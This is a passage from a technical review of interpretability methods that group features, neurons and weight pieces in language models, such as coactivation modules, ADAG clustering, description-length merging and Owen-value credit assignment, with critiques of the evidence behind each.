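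| Abstracts | Features in dictionary | In-block / off-block, co-occurrence | In-block / off-block, weighted by strength | Parent–child / child–child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 10.99 |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 11.75 |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 6.87 |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 2.44 |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 3.50 |
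| Computer science | 9,216 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 1.22 |

The first ratio is weak evidence, because the algorithm built the families from the same co-occurrence counts. Even families built from shuffled data might score above 1. The strength-weighted ratio is a somewhat more independent check. In the smallest computer science dictionary it is below 1, meaning that features in the same family were no more strongly connected than features from different families.

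The third ratio supports the parent-and-child structure, but it may partly reflect the design of the autoencoders. Each autoencoder allows a fixed number of active features per abstract (16, 32 or 64), and Bolik and colleagues point out that each newly active feature must therefore displace another. Two children might rarely fire together because of this limit. Also, only 23% to 41% of the features in each dictionary belonged to a family that met the interpretability standard.

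O'Neill and colleagues also tested the families in a search engine for papers by raising or lowering a whole family's weight in the query's embedding. A language model then tried to identify the change from the new search results, and did about as well as when they changed a single feature. Changing a family's weight worked better than rewriting the query in words only when they lowered a topic's weight. The researchers suggest that removing a broad topic requires lowering all its features, while adding one does not require raising every child feature. Because these features describe a finished embedding, the experiment does not show how groups of features work together inside a language model.

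### Functional lobes

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues looked for much larger groups, which they called lobes by analogy with the brain. They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, counted co-firing in blocks of 256 tokens, and applied their five similarity measures. They then chose the number of lobes and used spectral clustering to divide the features among them.

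When the features were divided into two lobes, one contained features that fire mostly on code and mathematics, and the other features for ordinary English. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures. To label the lobes, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block.

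They mainly asked whether features that fire together also have similar decoder directions, and they tested this in two ways. First, they clustered the same features by decoder cosine and measured how much information one set of clusters gave about the other, after correcting for chance. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on features it had not seen. Phi gave the closest match between firing and direction in both tests. Its result was 954 standard deviations from that of shuffled labels in the first test and 74 from that of random directions in the second.

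Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the match is. With 16,000 features, chance agreement varies so little that even a modest match can be hundreds of standard deviations from chance. The result is also compatible with the small test by Bhalla and colleagues, in which decoder cosine failed to separate colors, days and temperature. Features for code and for English could point in broadly different directions even if direction is a poor guide to which English features share a concept.

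The lobes are too coarse for most interaction measurements. Two lobes give only one pair to test, and ablating either would remove roughly half the dictionary. Li and colleagues showed that features are organized by type of text, but they did not ablate the lobes, so their study does not show that each lobe has a separate function.

### Coactivation modules

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues built small groups of features across layers and then intervened on them. They ran Gemma 2 2B on one prompt at a time, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features on the residual stream at each layer. At every token, they kept the five most active features in each layer. They linked two features in adjacent layers if the Pearson correlation of their activations across the prompt's tokens was above 0.9. Then they removed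 features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because these respond to many unrelated contexts. Each set of features that remained connected, directly or through other features, formed a module.

Features end up in the same module if a chain of links connects them, as in single-linkage clustering. If each link in the chain is a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring layers, features two layers apart are only guaranteed a correlation of 0.62, and features three layers apart 0.22. A module that spans most of the network could therefore contain features with quite different activity. Some of the links probably join successive copies of the same signal, because the residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer.

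The researchers used three tasks: the capital, currency and language of 10 countries; the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 words; and five transformations of eight verbs. Each prompt combines a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as capital city. They ablated each module by setting its features to zero and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect.

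The researchers next chose modules by hand to represent each concept and relation. The automatic descriptions of features were unreliable. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as about Scotland. For country facts, the researchers instead looked at how ablating a module changed the answer. Ablating the China module in a question about China's capital replaced "Beijing" with the capitals of other countries, mainly Madrid. This method did not work for the other two tasks, so they merged several influential modules for each concept and relation.

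To steer the model, they ablated the module for the concept in the question and amplified the module for another concept. If the question was about China's capital and the new concept was Nigeria, "Abuja" counted as a success. They changed relations the same way, then changed the concept and the relation together. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task and unit | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
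|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, modules | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, single strongest feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, modules | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation, modules | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, modules did 10 to 15 percentage points better than the single feature whose ablation had the largest effect. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents these concepts over groups of features. That is plausible, but modules may also have done better because they change more features at once. A comparison with other groups of the same size would show whether co-firing identifies the right features. Deng and colleagues ran the single-feature comparison only on country facts, the task where modules worked best overall. Modules had similar success rates on that task in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

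The verb results were much weaker. Changing the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked, so the 23% average comes entirely from capitalization (31%) and first letter (81%). Success at changing the verb also varied widely, averaging 6% for "possess" and 20% for "sink". When the researchers steered from "break" and "hide" to "sink" in the past tense, the model produced "sought" and "slid", so the "sink" module may represent words that begin with S. The researchers suggest that attention heads handle relations such as antonym better than any fixed set of features that promotes particular words.

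The modules also differed in how specific they were. The model answered every question correctly before any ablation. Ablating country modules left accuracy at 100% on verbs and on questions about other countries and facts, but reduced it to 93% on translation. Ablating translation modules left the other two tasks at 100% but reduced accuracy on other translations to 83%. Ablating verb modules reduced accuracy on all three tasks, to 73% for countries, 64% for translation and 63% for other verb questions. The verb modules evidently contained features that the model also needs for many other questions.

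Manual selection makes the success rates harder to interpret. For country facts, the researchers picked modules because ablating them changed answers in the expected way, then tested whether steering with them did too. However, the steering test used a differently worded question, so the modules were not tied to the original prompt. The researchers propose an automatic rule for future work, which would keep the most influential modules that recur in every prompt for a concept or relation, but their success rates do not measure how well that rule would work.

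The correlations are computed from very little data. The prompt for capitals gives three examples, for Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and ends with "The capital city of China is". It has about 30 tokens, and a sparse feature may be active on only one or two of them. If two features are active only on the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever each represents. A threshold of 0.9 is strict when correlations are computed over thousands of tokens, but features that fire only once can pass it easily.

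Deng and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing prompts. The main China modules from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and the language modules from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few links. For countries and translation, they kept only the features that appeared in every relevant prompt, which removes features that appeared in one prompt by accident. But the prompts share example countries or words and have nearly the same sentence structure, so this method would also keep features that depend on the template.

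### Why successful joint steering does not measure interaction

Steering the country and the fact together shows that the two modules can be combined, but it doesn't measure their interaction, because the three success rates are for different answers. For a question about China's capital, steering to Nigeria should produce "Abuja", steering to currency should produce "yuan", and steering to both should produce "naira". A second difference needs the same score in all four conditions, so it can't be computed from the rates of 96%, 93% and 90%.

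A proper measurement could use the logit margin of "naira" over the best alternative. Suppose this margin is −8 with no intervention, −3 with only the country changed, −3 with only the relation changed, and 2 with both changed. The interaction is 2 − (−3) − (−3) + (−8) = 0, so the two effects add up. Yet joint steering succeeds, because "naira" becomes the top answer only when both modules change. If "naira" has only one serious competitor, its probabilities in the four conditions are about 0.00, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.88, which gives an interaction of 0.79. So the same experiment can show no interaction in logits and a large one in probabilities.

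The results also do not show how a module's features combine. The whole module works better than its strongest feature alone, but the other features might contribute independently, serve as backups, or matter only in combination. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating or amplifying parts of the module separately and together.

### Uneven clusters and the subspaces they form

Methods that group all features connected by a chain of links can also produce groups of very uneven size. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, found this when they clustered sparse-autoencoder features for GPT-2 by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors instead of by co-firing. One of their methods followed chains of links, as Deng and colleagues' did, and usually produced a few big clusters and many with only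 a few features. They excluded clusters with three features or fewer and required 5 to 50 clusters to remain. No setting of the chain method met this requirement, but some settings of spectral clustering did.

For each spectral cluster, they reconstructed the model's activations using only that cluster's features and found the main directions in which the reconstructions varied. These directions define a subspace, a smaller space within the full activation space. They removed directions assigned to earlier clusters, so the subspaces did not overlap.

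They then tested whether each subspace held a distinct piece of information. In GPT-2, they used prompts for which earlier research had identified the information the model passes between layers, such as the previous token or the position of a name. They patched one subspace at a time, using a prompt where only that information differed. If the information is in one subspace, only one patch should have a large effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one has nearly all the effect.

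The best subspaces from feature clusters averaged 0.56 over five tests, just below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory. Simple baselines, such as random directions, scored between 0.21 and 0.38, so the clusters do contain some information about what the model keeps separate. Huang and Hahn's own method, which is designed to find independent subspaces and does not use sparse-autoencoder features, scored 0.71. It rotates the activation space and divides it so that, within each subspace, activations lie close to their nearest neighbors. Two settings, one with 10 clusters and one with 100, tied for the top clustering score, so the test did not identify a correct number of clusters.

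### Concepts whose features rarely fire together

Co-firing can miss a family if the concept has many values and different features cover different values. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts such as years, colors and temperature along curved, low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds. They describe three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold:

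- In *capture*, a small, fixed set of features fires for every value, and their strengths indicate the position on the manifold.
- In *shattering*, each feature covers its own region, so the features rarely fire together.
- In *dilution*, many features cover overlapping regions, so some pairs fire together and others exclude each other.

A co-firing method should find the whole family under capture, break it up under shattering, and recover only parts of it under dilution. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a concept took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupied.

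Features can help represent the same thing, such as a year, while their co-firing counts give little sign of it. Most of the autoencoders had features that respond to the last digit of a year and others that respond to the decade. Suppose that one feature fires on years ending in 7 and another on the 1980s, in a sample where each year of a century appears once. Each fires on 10 years, and they coincide once, in 1987. This is as often as expected by chance, so their phi coefficient is 0. If the 100 years appear among 9,900 other tokens that activate neither feature, phi rises to only 0.10. Features for the 1980s and 1990s never fire together, though both help represent the year.

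Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by their Ising couplings, which also link features that exclude each other. They checked whether each group's activity had a low-dimensional shape. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They still call such grouping "possible but unreliable", because features that respond to a mixture of things blur the pattern. In their tests on artificial data, the true groups were clearest when the autoencoder used a moderate number of active features and broke into fragments when it used many.

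A comparison by Bhalla and colleagues supports studying groups of features rather than single features. Across autoencoders trained on the same model, individual features matched poorly, but their combined activity on a particular manifold matched well. A family's members may therefore change from one autoencoder to the next even if the concept the family represents stays much the same.

### Unstable sets of active features

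A family is most useful if its members keep firing together when the wording changes. Bolik and colleagues tested a simple case, in which adjectives describe an object without changing what it is. In 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, they recorded which features were active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then "This is a yellow shovel". If features simply added together, the second set would contain the first, plus some features for yellow.

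Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features were no longer active. The loss grew with each adjective and was often larger in later layers. The trends were similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Absorption could explain part of this, since "yellow shovel" might activate a specific feature that replaces a general one. But an autoencoder design intended to reduce absorption showed broadly the same pattern, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause.

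Many of the lost features had not disappeared completely. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of them had been active earlier in the network. Of these, about 80% were close to the firing threshold on the noun, and few were strongly negative. A method that records only whether a feature fires treats a small drop across the threshold as a total loss. Measures that use activation strength would be less sensitive to such drops.

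These results do not directly contradict the stable modules that Deng and colleagues found. Bolik and colleagues count every active feature, however weak, while the modules contain only features that were among the five strongest at some token. Strong features may well survive changes in wording better. But Deng and colleagues built their modules from prompts with nearly the same wording, which is a much easier test of stability than adding adjectives. Which features are active matters for interaction measurements because setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect. Even if a group's membership stays fixed, its effect and its interactions can change from one sentence to the next because different members are active.

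## How are components grouped by attribution and causal importance?

Features that fire together can affect the output quite differently. Two other kinds of clustering take those effects into account. ADAG, which Arora and colleagues developed to automate making supernodes, groups neurons that depend on the same input tokens and support the same answers. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces, and researchers can then group the pieces that the network needs on the same inputs.

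### Attribution profiles

ADAG starts from attribution graphs whose nodes are MLP neurons of the original model instead of learned features. For each prompt, it sums the logits of the five most likely next tokens. It then multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of this sum with respect to that activation, and keeps the neurons whose product exceeds 0.5% of the sum. The gradients treat attention patterns and other nonlinear steps as fixed, as in the attribution graphs described earlier.

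Each remaining neuron then gets an attribution profile for each prompt, which consists of two lists of numbers. If m is the neuron's activation and x_i the vector for input token i, the lists are:

- *Input attribution*: for each input token i, x_i · ∂m/∂x_i, or how much of the neuron's activation comes from that token.
- *Output contribution*: for each candidate next token j, m × ∂(logit of j)/∂m, or how much the neuron adds to that token's logit.

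Researchers who group neurons by hand usually look at the text where a neuron fires most strongly and the words its output direction promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses longer-range effects. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used in most of their experiments, they sampled 128 neurons from each layer and traced their activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect the output at later tokens. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

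### How ADAG compares two neurons

ADAG turns the profiles into clusters in five steps:

1. For each prompt, calculate the cosine similarity of two neurons' input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions.
2. Set negative similarities to zero.
3. Combine the two similarities, a and b, with the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b).
4. Average the result over the prompts in which both neurons passed the 0.5% threshold. If there are none, the score is zero.
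5. Run spectral clustering on the scores, using a normalized Laplacian and a number of clusters set by hand.

The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller of the two similarities, so a pair scores well only if both are high. The table compares the harmonic mean with the ordinary mean for three made-up pairs.

| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | ADAG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
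| Agrees on both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 2 × 0.72 / 1.7 = 0.85 |
| Agrees only on inputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2 × 0.09 / 1.0 = 0.18 |
| Same inputs, opposite effects | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

ADAG thus combines an upstream and a downstream measure. In the earlier three-neuron example, neuron A responds to the same inputs as B but supports the same word as C. ADAG would give both pairs a score of zero, because A and B support different words and A and C are never active on the same input.

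The average in step 4 doesn't reflect how many prompts it is based on. Two neurons that both pass the threshold in just one of 50 prompts, and score 0.9 there, get the same average as two neurons that score 0.9 in all 50, although the evidence for grouping them is much weaker.

### Comparing clustering methods

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with other methods on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used three criteria. The first is imbalance, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. The second is the silhouette score. The third is the share of pairs within clusters that have wholly opposing effects, meaning that one neuron raises every candidate token's logit that the other lowers. These are the results with 64 clusters:

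| Method | Imbalance | Silhouette | Wholly opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG: harmonic mean, normalized Laplacian | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalized Laplacian | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalized Laplacian | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalized Laplacian | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the raw profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward's method on the raw profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
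| Spectral clustering on the raw profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

Both ordinary-mean rows set negative values to zero after averaging. Ward's method, a form of agglomerative clustering, merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance.

An imbalance of 4.16 would result if one of the 64 clusters held just over half of all the neurons and the others shared the rest equally. At 7.12, that cluster would hold about 90%. A cluster that large inevitably mixes neurons with different effects, so the first and third criteria largely measure the same failure.

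The normalized Laplacian seems to matter more than the harmonic mean. Without normalization, the harmonic mean produced more opposing pairs than k-means, and with normalization, even the ordinary mean produced very few. ADAG also has a built-in advantage on the third criterion, because a pair with wholly opposing effects has a negative output similarity and therefore a score of zero. Another variant had a better silhouette score, at 0.27.

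Spectral clustering also assigns every neuron to a group, even when the groups are poorly separated, as a silhouette score of 0.19 implies. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead has a language model form the groups and leaves weakly related features ungrouped.

### Ablating the clusters

Those criteria don't measure what a cluster does, so Arora and colleagues also set the neurons of one cluster at a time to zero. In the example below, the prompt is a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A language model produced the cluster labels by summarizing each cluster's profiles.

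| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |

Without the capital cluster, the model outputs the state instead of its capital, and without the Dallas cluster, it is uncertain which state the question is about. This fits earlier manual analyses, which found that the model first retrieves the state and then its capital. Most of the other clusters had little effect.

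Ablating the capital cluster also had this effect on a prompt whose answer is Sacramento, making "California" the top answer at 87.1%. City clusters were less consistent. On the Sacramento prompt, ablating the cluster labeled "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points lower than when the researchers ablated clusters for unrelated states. On a prompt whose answer is Atlanta, ablating the "Georgia Savannah" cluster cut "Atlanta" from roughly a third to 5.5%.

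The researchers ablated only one cluster at a time, so these results do not measure interactions. For the Dallas and capital clusters, the results include three of the four scores in the second difference. Measuring the fourth, the probability of "Austin" with both clusters at zero, would take one more run. But probability is a poor scale here because it cannot fall below zero, and ablating the capital cluster alone already reduces "Austin" to 0.2% or less. If ablating both left it near zero, the interaction would be about 0.965 − 0.527 − 0 + 0 = 0.44, mainly because of this floor. The logit margin between "Austin" and another answer would avoid the problem.

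The evidence for the cluster descriptions has a similar weakness. Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model each describe eight supernodes that researchers had made by hand. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the attributions. The language model matched the expert on inputs, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779, and did better on outputs, with 0.812 against 0.648. But the language model's figures are for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same score.

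The researchers also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes led the model to give harmful medical advice. They found that removing or amplifying certain small clusters changed how often this happened. Setting either of two clusters to zero stopped the harmful advice altogether, even though both had higher attributions on variants of the prompt that produced less harmful advice. Those correlations alone would have wrongly suggested that the clusters were protective. The researchers suspect that one of them supports instruction-following in general.

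### Splitting weights into pieces

ADAG groups neurons, but a neuron may itself take part in several computations. Parameter decomposition looks for smaller units in the weights. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is the product of two vectors:

W ≈ U1V1′ + U2V2′ + U3V3′ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along its V vector and outputs its U vector scaled in proportion. A piece belongs to a single matrix, but a computation may use several matrices in different layers, so recovering the whole computation can require grouping pieces together.

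The idea goes back to Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looked directly for whole components, each as large as the network and able to span any number of layers. The researchers trained the components so that they added up to the network's weights, were as simple as possible, and only a few of them were enough to reproduce the network's output on each input. They used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but it used a lot of memory and worked only within a narrow range of settings.

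That paper already contained the argument for merging pieces. Recording which of C pieces are active on an input takes log2 C bits to identify each active piece, plus α bits for its attribution. Two pieces that are always active together take 2 log2 C + 2α bits if listed separately, but only log2 C + 2α if they share one entry. With 1,024 pieces, merging the two saves 10 bits each time they are active.

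In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the compute needed by training rank-one pieces instead of full-size components. They also replaced gradients with a learned score, causal importance. They could leave the grouping implicit because they knew the true groups in their toy networks, but they noted that other networks would need an explicit algorithm.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted the method to text by letting a piece's importance depend on the surrounding tokens. In its example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows, but a score based on each token's own activation would be the same for both if their activations were the same. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* then used spectral clustering to group pieces by the Pearson correlation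 of their importance scores. This recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. In small language models it found clusters that seemed to track things such as verb tense, which the paper offers as hypotheses for causal tests.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method left about 10,000 pieces in use across 24 weight matrices. The model needed an average of 205 of these pieces, or 2.1%, at each token.

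### How training determines causal importance

Causal importance is a number g between 0 and 1 that an auxiliary network predicts for each piece at each token. During training, the researchers multiply every piece by a number between its g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, one with g = 0.3 may lose up to 70% of its strength, and one with g = 0 may disappear. The output must stay close to the original model's, while a penalty pushes every g toward 0. A piece should therefore keep a high g only if weakening it would change the output.

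The stochastic method draws the multipliers at random. The adversarial method also searches for the combination that does the most damage to the output. This makes the scores sensitive to some interactions that simpler tests miss:

- Suppose two pieces cancel each other out. Ablating both changes nothing, but ablating either one alone changes the output. A test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces at once would find neither of them important. The adversarial search would ablate just one and expose the error, so both should get high scores.
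- Suppose two pieces are redundant. Ablating them separately would miss both, but the search would ablate them together, so at least one of them should get a high score.

Bushnaq and colleagues write in their announcement of the method that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which nodes in their attribution graphs really affected the output.

The protection is incomplete, because some combinations of pieces with low scores still matter a great deal together. The damage was measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of unimportant pieces, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance also made the model somewhat worse, raising its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

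How a method treats redundancy also affects its clusters. If one of two redundant pieces is enough, the penalty favors giving a high score to only one of them on any input. The two would then rarely be important together, so a method that groups pieces by shared importance could separate them. ADAG, by contrast, would tend to cluster redundant neurons together if their attribution profiles were similar.

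### Merging pieces to shorten a description

Bushnaq and colleagues base their clustering algorithm on the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of data is the shortest. They first turn the importance scores into yes-or-no values, counting a piece as important at a token if its score is above 0.01. Under the OR rule, a group is important if at least one of its members is.

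The cost of a set of groups is the sum, over all groups i, of

s_i × (log2 k + α × r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens at which group i is important, and r_i is the number of rank-one pieces in group i.

The two terms correspond to two ways of sending someone an explanation. If the recipient already has the full list of groups, the message needs only the index of each important group, at log2 k bits per index. A recipient who wants to understand a single token without that list needs the matrices themselves, so the message gets longer as the number of pieces grows. The setting α determines how much the second kind of message counts.

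Merging two pieces saves an index whenever both are important, but if only one is, the description has to include the other as well. The table shows the calculation for two possible merges with k = 1,024 groups (so log2 k = 10) and α = 5.

| | Often needed together | Seldom needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where each piece is important | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens where both are important | 80 | 20 |
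| Tokens where at least one is important | 120 | 180 |
| Cost if separate | 200 × (10 + 5) = 3,000 | 200 × (10 + 5) = 3,000 |
| Cost if merged | 120 × (10 + 10) = 2,400 | 180 × (10 + 10) = 3,600 |
| Change | −600 | +600 |

The first merge shortens the description and the second lengthens it. The relevant count for the merged group is in the third row, which gives the number of tokens where at least one of the two groups is important. In its formula for the change in description length, the paper represents this count with the same symbol it used earlier for tokens where both groups are important. Only the "at least one" reading is consistent with the OR rule and with the paper's advice on choosing α.

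The table omits a small effect of merging, which is that having one fewer group makes every index slightly shorter. With 1,024 groups that are each important at 100 tokens on average, this saves about 144 bits in total. That is too little to reverse either result above, but it can change the result for rare pieces. For example, if two pieces are important at 10 tokens each and never at the same one, merging them raises the number of bits needed to encode them from 300 to 400, but the shorter indices save 144, so the total falls by 44. The objective can therefore favor merging unrelated rare pieces. Anyone who interprets a cluster of rare pieces should first check that its members are ever important at the same token.

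### The search and the choice of α

The algorithm begins with every piece in its own group. At each step, it calculates how much each possible merge would change the cost and ranks the merges from best to worst. It usually doesn't take the best one, because a series of merges that each look best at the time can lead to a poor final result. Instead, it picks a merge at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially with rank:

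probability ∝ exp(−0.2 × J), where J = 0 for the best merge, 1 for the next, and so on

With many candidates, the best merge has about an 18% chance of being chosen, and the top five have a combined chance of about 63%. The algorithm keeps merging until one group is left. The researchers then use the groups from the step at which further merging stopped shortening the description. Because the search is random, two runs on the same scores can produce different groups.

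Unlike ADAG, this method does not require a researcher to set the number of clusters, but the choice of α has a similar effect. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing α by considering two single pieces that are important equally often. If c is the probability that one is important when the other is, merging them shortens the description when

α < c / (1 − c) × log2(k) / 2

This is the same as requiring c > 2α / (2α + log2 k). With 10,000 groups, the pieces must coincide at least 13% of the time if α is 1, 43% if α is 5, and 75% if α is 20. An α of zero would merge everything into one group, and a very large α would leave nearly every piece on its own. The formula can be used to convert a chosen degree of overlap into a value of α, but not to decide which degree to choose. The researchers did not carefully test different values of α.

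The algorithm also compares importance only at the same token, which is a serious limitation for attention because attention moves information between tokens. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The pieces that form the query act at the current token, while the pieces that form the key act at the token that followed the earlier occurrence. These pieces may work together constantly but never be important at the same position, in which case the algorithm would have no basis for grouping them.

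Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the clusters. They found that single pieces were usually interpretable, and they built their attribution graphs from those. Their model was small, and a larger one might have computations that are harder to understand piece by piece. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of grouping depends on how well the original units were chosen. Training may also reduce the need to study interactions. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that the pieces may interact in simpler ways than they could in the worst case. They suspect this is because training requires that the pieces can be ablated in arbitrary combinations, which is hard when they interact heavily.

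### Shared importance compared with other measures

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether shared importance is the right basis for these groups, which is a separate question from how to merge them. The test kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the similarity measure. It covered 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with those mechanisms.

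Grouping by shared importance scored 0.99 when it used the full range of importance scores from 0 to 1. When it instead counted a piece as important only if its score was above a threshold, it scored 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1 but 0.76 with 0.01, Bushnaq and colleagues' default. The lower threshold probably includes many weak scores that carry little information about which pieces belong together. Mayner had expected the main alternative, Fisher cosine, to do best. It compares how small changes to the pieces would alter the output, and it scored −0.01, no better than chance.

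Scoring every measure at the correct number of clusters made the test easier. Shared importance performed at chance on 27 decompositions built so that the scores contained no information about the groups, while Fisher cosine scored 0.36.

Mayner also compared the measures on the language model with 67 million parameters, using 1,024 clusters. The model has no known true groups, so the comparison relied on ablation. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which the model should continue with "her". Ablating the relevant clusters lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 when the clusters were based on shared importance, and by 1.7 and 1.8 when they were based on two gradient-based alternatives. With everything else ablated, the importance-based clusters restored almost all of the lost log-probability, while the alternatives restored almost none.

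Ablating the importance-based clusters also did more damage to unrelated predictions, so part of their larger effect may come from components that the model needs for many purposes. Mayner also planned to compare the interactions between clusters, but the test required 256 exactly matched pairs in each condition. The importance-based clusters produced none, so the experiment gave no interaction values.

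## How does a partition explainer divide credit through a tree of clusters?

A partition explainer uses a tree of clusters to divide credit for a model's score among its components. It splits the score between the two clusters at the top of the tree, then splits each cluster's share between the smaller clusters inside it, and so on down to single components. The theory comes from work on dividing gains among players who belong to groups. The best-known software applies the method to a model's inputs, so using it on heads or neurons takes some adaptation.

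### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to players in groups. The Owen value averages a player's contribution over only the orders in which the members of each group enter one after another, whereas the Shapley value averages over every order. Shuffling the groups, and then the members within each group, gives a random order of this kind.

He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, restate the formula. If there are m groups and component i belongs to a group B with b members, the Owen value of i is the sum, over all choices of R and S, of

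[r! (m − r − 1)! / m!] × [s! (b − s − 1)! / b!] × [v(R ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ S)]

R is a set of r whole groups other than B, and S is a set of s members of B other than i. The first factor is the probability that exactly the groups in R enter before B. The second is the probability that exactly the members in S enter before i within B. The last bracket is what i adds when it enters after R and S.

The first factor uses m, the number of groups, but Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, prints the number of components instead. If two components form one group and a third is on its own, the weights for a member of the larger group would add up to 1/2 instead of 1. The error seems to be only in the printed formula, because Fulop's code reproduces the results of existing software.

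As an example, take three components. Components a and b are interchangeable, and the score is 6 if at least one of them is intact. Component c adds another 4, but only if a or b is intact too. With a and b in one group and c on its own, four orders are allowed:

| Order of entry | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| c, a, b | 10 | 0 | 0 |
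| c, b, a | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Owen value) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley value also uses the orders a, c, b and b, c, a. In both, c enters between the other two and adds 4. Including them raises c's credit to 2.67 and lowers the credits of a and b to 3.67 each.

The group {a, b} receives 8 in total. This is also its Shapley value in the quotient game, which treats each group as a single player. The pair adds 6 if it enters before c and 10 if it enters after, for an average of 8. He and colleagues note that the two values are always equal. A group's total therefore depends only on scores measured with every group either fully intact or fully ablated.

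Grouping components weakens the fairness guarantee of Shapley values. Interchangeable members of the same group receive equal credit, and so do interchangeable groups, but interchangeable components in different groups may not. Suppose the score is 1 if at least two of three identical components are intact, and 0 otherwise. Each component has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a and b form a group, c can be added only before or after both of them, and it doesn't change the score in either case. Its Owen value is therefore 0, while a and b receive 1/2 each.

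### Groups within groups

Clustering algorithms often produce several levels of groups. Owen suggested extending his value to such hierarchies in his original paper, as Besner points out in *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values* (2018). Winter developed the idea in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989). Vidal-Puga illustrates it in *Implementation of the Levels Structure Value* (2002) with the European Parliament, whose members belong to parties, which may in turn have formal ties to parties of similar ideology.

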